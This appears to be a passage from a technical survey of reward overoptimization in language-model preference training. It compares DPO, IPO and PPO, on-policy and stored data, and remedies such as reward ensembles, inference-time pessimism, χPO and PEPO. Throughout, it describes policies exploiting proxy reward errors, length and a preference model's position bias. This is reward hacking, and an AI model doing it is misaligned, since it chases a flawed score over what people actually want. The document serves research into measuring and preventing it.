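- **Falling entropy.** With DPO and IPO, the probabilities of these tokens first became more even and later more concentrated. The turning point often coincided with the peak in quality.
- **Falling total probability.** With the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens together lost probability, so the model more often chose an unlikely token. This can make it switch languages in the middle of an answer.

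Both measures take little compute because they need no judge. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when the entropy falls below a threshold. Their evidence is that the curves turn at similar times, but they do not report how much quality this rule would preserve.

Some developers, including the Llama 3.1 and Nemotron teams, add a term to the loss that keeps preferred responses likely. In Shi and colleagues' tests with DPO, this term had little effect on quality when it barely changed the likelihood of those responses. Even with the term, that likelihood can end up too high or too low.

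### Length

Length is the best-known feature that direct methods exploit. Zhao and colleagues, for example, saw SLiC's summaries keep getting longer. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether length explains the decline by adding a length correction to the loss of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The corrected model had a higher win rate after adjusting for length, but did worse than the uncorrected model at low KL. Both models still overoptimized, so length doesn't fully explain the decline, and the correction may have made it worse.

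In summaries that each model generated, length alone explained more of the variation in log(π/π_ref) for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more at low KL than at high KL. One proposed explanation is that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features first.

The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, and for text the policy itself generates, the sum is positive on average. Longer summaries can therefore have larger log-ratios even if the policy has no preference for length. This would inflate the correlation, though it doesn't obviously explain the difference between model sizes.

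Shi and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between the likelihood of preferred responses and the average length of answers in the larger Cohere models. The correlation was −0.11 at 7 billion parameters and 0.20 at 35 billion.

### Separate penalties and a separate preference model

Later researchers have also questioned using a single τ for every pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts τ for each pair during training. The method estimates how clearly the policy would separate the winner from the loser if training had used a slightly smaller or slightly larger τ. It computes these estimates by combining the token scores of the current and reference policies, which takes little extra compute. If either value would separate the pair better than the current τ, the method uses that value for the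 pair.

Lee and colleagues report that using a separate τ for each comparison gives better results than ordinary DPO on chat benchmarks. They also report a more efficient trade-off between win rate and KL than a method that periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. In Gao and colleagues' PPO experiments, changing a single penalty only moved the policy along the same gold-reward curve. Separate values of τ can do more, because they change how much each comparison contributes to training as well as how far the policy moves.

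Direct methods may also do worse because they lack a separate preference model. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, studied why DPO works better when repeated in rounds and identified the explicit preference model used in those rounds as a key factor. The paper's method trains such a model first, then transfers what it has learned to the policy without repeated rounds. Zhang reports results comparable to iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. If this holds up, new responses are only part of the reason iterative training does better.

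## One loss trained on fresh and on stored responses

PPO and DPO differ in both loss and data, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. But a direct method can also run on-policy. The policy generates two responses to each prompt, a preference model trained on the stored comparisons picks the winner, and the method applies its usual loss to the new pair. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used this to compare on-policy and offline training with the same loss. They chose IPO over PPO because PPO is designed for on-policy samples, and it is unclear how to run PPO on stored ones.

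### On-policy and offline IPO

The comparisons came from four public datasets: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side chatbot answers from Chat Arena. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model relabeled every pair. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on the relabeled pairs. In the on-policy runs, a proxy preference model of the same size trained on those pairs and then labeled the policy's own responses.

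Both versions therefore learned from the same gold labels, but the on-policy version did so only indirectly, through a proxy that makes mistakes. On-policy training has a clear advantage in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is correct, but it could have had no advantage here.

The gold model compared each policy with a strong opponent on 2,048 prompts. The opponent was trained on-policy with the gold model's own labels. On all four datasets, the win rates of both versions rose and then fell as KL increased. The on-policy version generally had a higher win rate at the same KL and a higher peak. The gap between the peaks was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Tang and colleagues reported these results mostly as plots and fitted no curves, so there are no α and β values to compare with those for PPO.

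They then tested five possible explanations for the gap.

### Coverage and response quality

An on-policy run trains on responses from many successive policies, so its data may simply cover a wider range. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all of the roughly 128,000 pairs from an on-policy run, with the proxy's labels. Training a new policy on these pairs in their original order reproduced the on-policy run almost exactly, as expected. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline, with several learning rates and penalty strengths.

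Training on the shuffled data improved little on ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to the on-policy result. Coverage alone therefore does not explain the gap between offline and on-policy training on the other datasets. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses do not have to come from the latest policy.

The proxy also labeled the shuffled pairs, so having a separate preference model was not enough to close the gap either. The shuffled runs lacked the match between each pair and the policy training on it. The order of the pairs would make no difference if training always reached a single best policy for its data, so the effect of shuffling must come from the path that training takes.

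Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training falls short because the stored responses are not good enough. They generated new pairs with the final on-policy policies, which had high win rates, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these better responses improved only slightly on the starting policy, even with 20,000 steps and a tuned learning rate.

They think this conflicts with the theory of IPO, which they read as predicting an improvement over whichever policy generated the data. But IPO's ideal solution maximizes the chance of beating the data's responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. It should therefore beat those responses more often than the starting policy does, but it need not beat them half the time. The small gain is still disappointing. One likely reason is that both responses in each pair are good, so the loss pushes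 down a response that is better than most of what the starting policy produces.

### Better classifiers, worse generators

A trained policy can also classify pairs by its implicit reward, but the proxy preference model may classify them more accurately and so give the on-policy runs a better signal.

The proxy was more accurate than the offline policies. It agreed with the gold model on about 70% to 90% of its training pairs, compared with a peak of about 70% for the offline policies. It was also more accurate on the responses generated during on-policy training, but its accuracy there fell as the policy moved away from the stored data. This could explain part of the on-policy version's eventual decline.

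But policies that classified responses more accurately did not tend to generate better ones. Like Rafailov and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found little correlation between offline policies' accuracy on the stored pairs and their win rate. The on-policy policies generated better responses, even though their accuracy on those pairs stayed slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

A policy can have one skill without the other because classification depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. With the penalty used in these runs, τ = 0.1, the IPO loss for a pair is lowest when this difference, ρ, equals 5. (The loss in the paper's main text implies a different target, but the loss in its appendix matches the description of the penalty.) A policy can reach this target by making the winner about 150 times less likely and the loser about 22,000 times less likely. It then classifies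 the pair correctly but almost never produces the winner, and the lost probability goes to other responses.

The measured probabilities moved in this direction. The stored winners became less likely in every type of run, and the drop was largest in offline runs. As the null-space argument shows, the stored pairs do not determine which responses gain the lost probability. In an on-policy run, a response that gains probability by accident soon appears in a sample, and the proxy evaluates it. If the proxy correctly ranks it low, training lowers its probability again.

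On-policy training can make results worse when the proxy is wrong. The preference models compared pairs of responses and slightly favored the response in one position, even after training designed to prevent this. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy training easily exploited the remaining bias, so they queried the preference model with each pair in both orders and compared the results.

The policies trained on-policy were also far from IPO's optimum. A policy at that optimum would rank its own responses correctly if the gold preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, but none of the trained policies ranked pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance.

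### Another loss and larger policies

IPO is a contrastive loss that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and this contrast might be what fails offline. Tang and colleagues tested this by replacing IPO with a loss that fine-tunes the policy on the better response in each pair. The on-policy version still did better on most datasets, but on Chat Arena the offline version did as well, and slightly better at high KL.

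With this simpler loss, shuffled on-policy data gave about the same results as on-policy training. Coverage may therefore explain the gap for this loss, though not for IPO. This fits the example above, since a loss that only raises the probability of winning responses can't be reduced by lowering the probability of both responses. The match holds only over the range of KL these runs reached.

Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters, keeping the same proxy, but the gap remained. The best win rates were higher at 3 billion parameters than at 770 million, but came at a similar KL. In two of the three tasks they compared across sizes, moving to 11 billion parameters brought training on shuffled data much closer to on-policy training. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly, and it is unclear whether it would ever catch up fully.

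So none of the five explanations is sufficient for IPO. Coverage has the most support, because it accounts for much of the gap on Chat Arena, with the simpler loss and perhaps in larger policies.

### Data close to the starting policy

Tang and colleagues also looked for stored data that would work better. They built new sets of pairs from the starting policy and from on-policy checkpoints after 800 and 4,000 steps, and labeled them all with the gold model.

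| First response | Second response | Offline result |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, close to the starting policy | Original dataset | Among the best |
| Starting policy | Step 800 | Among the best |
| Step 800 | Step 4,000 | Clearly worse |
| Step 4,000 | Step 4,000 | Clearly worse |

The original responses count as close to the starting policy because supervised fine-tuning had used all of them. Having at least one response that the starting policy would plausibly produce helped. Greater contrast between the two responses did not help by itself, since pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 also differ in quality.

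Such data make early offline training resemble on-policy training, because the loss changes the probability of responses that the policy actually generates. This advantage fades as the policy moves away from the data, which would explain why offline runs on the original data improve at first and then decline.

*3D-Properties* (2024) reports a similar result for DPO on the MATH problem set. It compares four mixtures of on-policy and other responses, with the policy generating eight candidates per problem. One mixture, common in industry, takes only the rejected response from the policy. Training was most stable and performance best when both the preferred and rejected responses came from the policy.

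### What the comparison leaves out

On-policy IPO learns only which of two responses was preferred, while PPO also uses the size of the reward, a value function and a clipping rule. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places on-policy preference training between offline preference training and reinforcement learning. A result for on-policy IPO may therefore describe only part of what PPO does.

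The penalty may also have been effectively weaker in the version trained on stored responses, since the penalty in a direct loss fades on stored pairs. Plotting win rate against KL controls for how far each policy moved, but not for the direction it moved in. Better regularization could therefore be one reason fresh responses help.

The tuning was unequal too. Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs with three learning rates, three penalty strengths and two training lengths, but used one setting for all the on-policy runs. This gave offline training more chances to reach a high win rate, so it probably makes the gap between the peaks look smaller than it is. However, the on-policy setting came partly from earlier work that tuned it extensively on OpenAI's summaries, one of the datasets with a large gap. With only one setting, the plots also don't show how much the on-policy curve depends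 on tuning.

All the prompts came from the training sets, and the models were small T5 models, well behind the best of their time.

### Correcting for stale responses

Generating and labeling new responses is expensive, so later researchers tried to imitate on-policy data by reweighting stored pairs. This technique is called importance sampling, and the weighted loss of Nguyen and colleagues is one example. Their loss matches the on-policy loss on average only if the reference policy can produce every response the current policy can.

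A language model meets this condition in theory because it gives every response some probability, but a finite dataset does not. Suppose the current policy produces some response half the time, while the reference policy produced it once in a billion. That response would almost certainly be missing from 100,000 stored pairs, and reweighting those pairs can't make up for its absence. If it did appear, its probability ratio would be 500 million, while the best cap on the weights in the experiments was about 2.7.

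Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on summaries, passing through the data twice. With the weakest penalty, the win rates of DPO and most of the other offline methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The weighted version stopped drifting at a d of about 5.5, or 30 nats, and its win rate did not fall. On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's answers over the dataset's 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO's answers.

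The average weight fell during training, which supports the idea that the method acts partly like early stopping. Nguyen and colleagues compared the method only with other offline methods, so we don't know how much of the gap to on-policy training it closes.

Ackermann and colleagues apply the same weights to the reward model used by PPO. A reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere will fit best where its data are concentrated. If all the data come from the reference policy, even an infinite amount will not make the model accurate for a later policy's responses. Reweighting moves the best fit toward those responses.

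That argument is sound, but the language experiments barely test it, because the power of 0.001 made the weights nearly equal. Powers up to 0.03 let the weights vary much more, yet win rates across this range stayed between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend. Ordinary PPO's win rate was 64.4%. The improvement over PPO therefore seems to depend little on the weights.

They also tested Weighted Preference Optimization, an earlier correction for DPO that weights pairs by their probability under the current policy. The weights don't account for how likely the responses were to enter the dataset. Its win rates were within about 3 points of DPO's in all six settings, higher in three and lower in three.

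### Faster learning from fresh comparisons

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), Kim, Yun and colleagues give a theoretical reason for on-policy DPO to do better. After each round, the policy is closer to the target, so its responses are more informative about the remaining differences. For a simple class of policies, they prove that the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε grows with log(1/ε). If all the comparisons come from the starting policy, it grows with 1/ε² in the worst case. Reaching an error of 0.01 rather than 0.1 then takes about twice as many comparisons on-policy and, in the worst case, 100 times as many offline.

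The proof assumes that every new label follows the true preferences. In the DeepMind experiment, the new labels came from a proxy, and collecting more of them does not correct the proxy's errors. The theory then implies that training moves quickly toward the policy that is optimal under the proxy. That could help early in training, when the proxy is still accurate, but could also speed up overoptimization later.

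Kim and colleagues measure coverage by how well the sampling policy represents the target. In the shuffling experiment, coverage referred to the full collection of responses. The shuffled data contained samples from the later, better policies, so this theory does not explain why those samples helped IPO so little.

### How the sampling distribution changes the target

Sampling can also change which policy is optimal. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, start from the exact solution for IPO with unlimited data:

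π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/τ)

Here w(y) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. Changing that distribution changes w and therefore the optimal policy.

For example, suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −3 in the Bradley–Terry model and are equally likely under the reference policy. The table gives the odds that the optimal policy produces A rather than B at τ = 0.1.

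| Sampled responses | IPO, odds of A to B | DPO, odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% A, 5% B, 90% C | 1.6 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 45% A, 45% B, 10% C | 8.2 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |

When most comparisons are with C, both A and B nearly always win, so IPO hardly separates them. When A and B are often compared with each other, the difference between them affects IPO's result more. DPO's optimum stays the same because one policy exactly fits every pair's preference probability, however often each pair appears. This holds only if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Chen and colleagues find that, in general, DPO's optimum can also depend on sampling.

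In the DeepMind experiment, the on-policy and offline runs therefore had different optima even though they used the same loss. As an on-policy run improved, more of its comparisons were between good responses, which would separate the best ones more strongly. This change in the optimum could explain part of the on-policy advantage.

If preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, sampling can even change the ranking. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. If the comparisons sample all three equally, w is 0.51 for A and 0.66 for B, so IPO favors B even though A beats both rivals. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution prevents this for all possible preferences. But if one response beats every other, some distribution that depends on the preferences ranks it first, and they construct one by sampling strong responses more often.

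### Repeated rounds

Developers often run preference training in rounds, using the latest policy to generate new comparisons and sometimes making it the new reference policy. Chen and colleagues model this by solving IPO exactly in each round. They vary the share of on-policy samples and how closely the reference follows the latest policy.

Repetition can keep the policy from settling if preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. With a fixed, uniform reference and only on-policy samples, their condition implies that the policy keeps oscillating when τ is below about 0.115. As one response becomes more likely, training increasingly favors the response that beats it. If the reference policy is always the latest policy, the policy oscillates at any τ.

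When preferences follow a consistent order, the policy can instead collapse onto one response. This happens in the limit if each round uses the latest policy as its reference. A fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but a small τ can still leave nearly all the probability on the top response. This concentration reduces variety rather than quality when the preferences are correct, but a policy trained on a proxy's preferences would concentrate on the response the proxy ranks highest, whether or not people like it.

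Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on preferences among four responses per prompt, derived from human ratings in Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset. They found 118 cases with cycles and 4,924 with a strongly consistent order. Smaller τ and references that followed the policy more closely led to stronger oscillation in the cases with cycles and more collapse in the consistently ordered ones. They applied the formula 3,000 times and trained no language models. Real training rarely solves each round exactly or repeats it so often, so it is unknown how fast these effects occur in practice.

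### How much the source of responses explains

Ackermann and colleagues judged PPO and DPO with the same gold model, and PPO did not win consistently. It should have if fresh responses accounted for the whole difference between the two methods. The table gives win rates against the responses in each dataset.

| Task | Model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion | 43.7% | 62.9% |
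| Summaries | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 76.1% | 80.5% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 64.8% | 47.3% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 70.3% | 64.9% (GRPO) |
| Chat | Pythia, 1 billion | 12.4% | 21.3% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 67.6% | 66.1% |

Each method did better in three of the six settings. All but the first row come from a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. On summaries, DPO training stopped after 100,000 samples because further training made the results worse, while PPO used 300,000 for the smaller models. In a separate test that varied the amount of preference data, DPO did better with few comparisons and PPO did better with many. That is plausible if PPO's advantage depends on a reward model good enough to judge new responses.

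The source of responses can therefore explain why an on-policy method gets more quality from the same KL and reaches a higher peak, as IPO did on all four datasets. It can't explain why DPO sometimes beats PPO, or why gold reward eventually falls, since that happened with both fresh and stored responses. How much of the difference it explains is still unmeasured. Measuring this would require running offline DPO, on-policy DPO and PPO with the same starting policy and stored comparisons, and using the same proxy for both on-policy methods.

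## Ensembles and pessimism as tests of where each method fails

Training on fresh responses gave IPO a higher peak but did not prevent the later fall. Researchers have therefore tried to correct the learned signal, mostly through pessimism, which means assuming a low value when a score is uncertain. These corrections also help show how each method fails. If a correction stops overoptimization in best-of-n but not in PPO, either the two methods exploit different errors or PPO exploits the same errors further.

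### Reward ensembles under best-of-n and PPO

Reward models trained from different random seeds make partly different mistakes. If one model overrates a response, the others may still score it correctly, so disagreement suggests that a score is unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) used this idea with both best-of-n and PPO in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

Coste and colleagues rebuilt Gao and colleagues' setup with open models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 44 million. The five proxies in each ensemble were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. The researchers ran the main experiments both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped.

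Coste and colleagues tested the plain mean of the five scores and two pessimistic rules. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score:

r(y) = min( r₁(y), …, r₅(y) )

Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

r(y) = mean of the scores − λ · variance of the scores

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies the rules to two invented responses.

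| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 2.6 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

B has the higher mean because one model greatly overrates it, but both pessimistic rules select A. With λ = 0.1, the uncertainty-weighted rule would still select B.

For best-of-n, both pessimistic rules prevented any fall in gold reward up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, with clean and with noisy labels. Averaging the ensemble's scores prevented a fall only with clean labels. At the largest n, the ensembles' gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for single proxies with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. All three rules produced gains of this size, so much of the improvement probably comes from combining several models rather than from pessimism. Single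 proxies may be past their peak at n = 12,500, in which case the gain over a single proxy at its best n would be smaller.

With PPO, the pessimistic rules alone reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of τ = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single proxy, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, which substantially lowered the final gold reward.

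One explanation is that PPO can find responses that all five models overrate. Coste and colleagues measured the variance of the models' scores during PPO training. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean score, but only by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The gold reward still fell somewhat under that rule when there was no KL penalty, so the remaining errors were probably ones that the models shared. All five had the same pretraining and were trained on the same comparisons, so if those comparisons led one model to overrate long answers, they would probably have the same effect on the others.

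The other explanation is that PPO moved farther from the initial policy than best-of-n did. The PPO plots extend to a KL of 150, while best-of-n stopped at 8.4 nats. These figures aren't on the same scale, because the PPO estimate averages half the squared log-ratio, which is close to the true KL only when the policy has changed little. But PPO probably did move farther, and a KL penalty can act like early stopping, so the small penalty may have kept the policy within the range where the ensemble still worked. Comparing the two methods at equal proxy reward would help separate the explanations.

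Ensembles of four and five models performed similarly, and both usually did better than ensembles of three. The pessimistic rules also helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the policy, so larger reward models and ensembles can be combined.

### Pessimism when selecting a response

With a single reward model, best-of-n needs another way to allow for unreliable scores. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from how accurate the proxy is on ordinary responses. Let ε² be its mean squared error on samples from the reference policy. For any other policy π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

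average error under π ≤ √(C · ε²), where C = E_π[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

The coverage coefficient C equals 1 for the reference policy and grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. These responses contribute little to ε², so the proxy's errors on them can be large even when ε² is small.

For best-of-n, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so the possible error grows with the square root of n. Huang and colleagues compare best-of-n with any better policy, whose coverage coefficient is C*. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of that policy by at most

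C*/n + ε√n

The first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the better policy's. The second grows because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the proxy overrates. Even with the best n, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible algorithm achieves a shortfall of order ε. For ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046. This is a worst case, since a proxy with a large ε may still rank responses correctly.

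In best-of-n, a single number controls both how many candidates there are and how strongly selection favors high scores. Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It aims for the policy

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, r(y) − c) / τ

where the cutoff c makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the exact optimum when the penalty is τ times the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2, in place of the KL divergence. The algorithm approximates it in three steps:

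1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the value of c for which max(0, r(y) − c)/τ averages 1 over the sample.
3. Go through the responses in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to that quantity, and return the first one that passes.

A response's weight now grows linearly with its score rather than exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely as under the reference policy, whereas exponential tilting with the same τ allows a factor of up to 22,000. For a fixed τ, the guaranteed performance does not get worse as N grows, because extra samples only improve the approximation. However, the best τ depends on C* and ε, which a developer does not know.

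Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K (school mathematics), mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and MATH (harder mathematics). The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, Phi-3-Mini, first for the pessimistic method and then for best-of-8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | +0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | +3.4 / +3.3 |
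| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +5.6 / +4.1 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +18.4 / +15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.0 / +12.1 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +12.4 / +13.1 | +21.1 / +16.2 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

The pessimistic method did better in eight of the twelve cases, but many of the differences are not statistically significant. The clearest gain came with OASST on GSM8K, where best-of-8,192 was worse than a single random sample. With Llama-RM, pessimism made almost no difference. The comparison also favors the pessimistic method because it used the best τ in each case, while best-of-n had a fixed n. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because these answers are either right or wrong. For such answers, their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal.

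### Novelty as a penalty

*From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes this approach as too conservative because it penalizes all unfamiliar responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. The paper's method, caution, estimates how unfamiliar each response is to the reward model and subtracts a penalty from its score.

The estimate reverses an idea from reinforcement learning, where agents receive a bonus for reaching states that a small network predicts badly. A predictor network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model, so its error should be small on similar responses and large on unusual ones. Training the predictor requires prompts but no preference labels.

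The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, OASST as the reward model, and a predictor trained only on GSM8K responses. The table gives the peak accuracy in percent, followed by the accuracy at n = 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
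| Novelty penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty raised the peak and removed most of the later fall. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. The reward model was evidently harmful there, but familiarity may also be a useful score in its own right. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the required format, which may be why it was unfamiliar. Part of the gain could therefore come from better formatting, which would not carry over to open-ended requests.

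Accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0% when the predictor learned to reproduce the reward model's features, but never exceeded 74.9% when it learned to reproduce the output of a random network. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but selected worse answers. The paper's explanation is that they also became good at predicting the features of unusual responses, so their errors no longer identified those responses.

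### Why a KL penalty gives a weak guarantee

The coverage coefficient also applies to DPO's implicit reward. Suppose a policy raises one response's probability from one in a million to 10% and scales down all the others by the same factor. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.06 nats, about the same as for best-of-7, but its coverage coefficient is about 10,000, compared with 3.8 for best-of-7.

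The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while C averages the ratio itself. A large increase in a rare response's probability therefore adds little to KL but a lot to C. A KL penalty can allow such an increase even when the data contain almost no evidence about that response.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish two kinds of guarantee by how much the data must cover. An algorithm with a single-policy guarantee does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. An all-policy guarantee also requires the data to cover every other policy that training might choose, including bad ones. DPO has only an all-policy guarantee. If the data miss some responses, DPO can overrate one of them and do worse than a policy the data cover well.

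### Changing the DPO link function

Their remedy, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one function in the DPO loss. With z = π(y)/π_ref(y), the loss for a stored pair is

−log σ( τ · [ φ(z_w) − φ(z_l) ] )

where z_w and z_l are the ratios for the winner and the loser. DPO uses φ(z) = log z, and χPO uses

φ(z) = z + log z

χPO also clips the scaled difference to a fixed range. The extra z corresponds to a chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues keep the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can set a response's probability to zero, and DPO's method of expressing the reward through the policy would then fail.

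The extra term makes large increases in probability unnecessary. Suppose the loser's probability stays at its reference value. To give the winner a 73% chance of being preferred at τ = 0.1, DPO has to make it 22,000 times as likely, while χPO has to make it only about 9 times as likely. But the logarithm dominates for small z, so χPO can lower a loser's probability almost as far as DPO can.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses. The table uses a version of their example with 1,000 comparisons.

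| Response | Reference probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 |
| Filler | 49.9% | 0 |

The learner is given these rewards but not which rare response is the good one. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the 1,000 comparisons, and then the learner can only guess. If it guesses wrong at τ = 0.05, DPO gives the bad response a probability of 96%, for an average true reward of 0.02, far below the reference policy's 0.25. χPO gives the bad response a probability of 0.5% and the safe response nearly all the rest, for an average true reward of 0.50.

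DPO also lowers the probability of the safe response from 50% to 4%, even though that response is the best in the data. A larger τ would protect DPO here, but it would also keep the policy closer to the reference when the learned reward is right. Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no τ works well for DPO. Adding a loss term that keeps typical responses likely does not fix the problem in general either.

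Their theorem gives χPO a single-policy guarantee. With a suitable τ, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of a chosen policy grows in proportion to C*/ε², where ε is now the allowed gap in reward. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so a developer cannot use it to work out how many comparisons a real model needs. The guarantee also relies on the Bradley–Terry model, and they prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

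The proof also assumes a limit on how much the implicit rewards of any two responses can differ, including responses that appear in no comparison. The clipping in the loss applies only to stored pairs, so it does not enforce this limit on other pairs. Changing φ alone therefore does not fix DPO's lack of constraints on unseen responses.

### PEPO and unknown data sources

χPO's guarantee also assumes that the reference policy generated the stored responses. Developers often use data from other models instead. UltraFeedback, a common public dataset, contains responses from a range of models including GPT-4, and outsiders cannot find out what probability GPT-4 gave each response. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, avoid this assumption with an ensemble of policies.

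Their method, PEPO, works in three steps:

1. Split the comparisons into L separate parts.
2. Train one policy on each part with a slightly modified DPO loss. The policies share one frozen language model, and each adds its own small set of trained weights.
3. Generate responses with probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the policies gives them, after an adjustment that puts the policies on a common scale.

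A response therefore needs support from every policy. To sample exactly from this distribution, PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts or rejects it according to the lowest probability that any policy assigns it. This takes longer when the policies disagree. For the large experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token.

An example with three responses shows why the source of the data matters. The best response made up 93% of the data, but the reference policy gave it a probability of only 0.025%. χPO treated this low probability as a sign of uncertainty and chose another response. PEPO found the best response because the data contained plenty of evidence for it. When the reference policy matched the data, both methods did better than DPO.

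With UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped considerably. PEPO's win rate rose and then leveled off once L, the number of policies, reached three for the Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Using too many policies reduced quality in two of the models because each policy had less data. The table shows win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark.

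| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These figures are for each method's best epoch, so they show that PEPO peaked higher than the other two remedies, but not how much each method declined afterward.

Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for PEPO that measures coverage against the actual data. It applies only when the prompts and responses form a finite list and each has its own adjustable probability. The error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for a language model. The proof covers only exact sampling, not the token-by-token approximation. The evidence for PEPO in language models is therefore mainly experimental.

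They also tested whether early stopping could replace such remedies. For every DPO model they examined, the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses tended to go with higher win rates. This agrees with Rafailov and colleagues' finding that training loss is a poor indicator of quality. A developer can still stop early by having a judge compare responses generated at each checkpoint, but this takes more work than computing the loss.

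### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Used with | What it adds | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward ensemble | Best-of-n, PPO | Several reward models, all of which score every response | The models do not share the same error |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-n | A different selection rule | A suitable τ |
| Novelty penalty | Best-of-n | A small predictor trained on unlabeled responses | Unfamiliar responses are the ones the proxy overrates |
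| χPO | DPO | A changed loss | The reference policy generated the data |
| PEPO | DPO | Several policies, all of which run during generation | The policies disagree about responses that one of them overrates |

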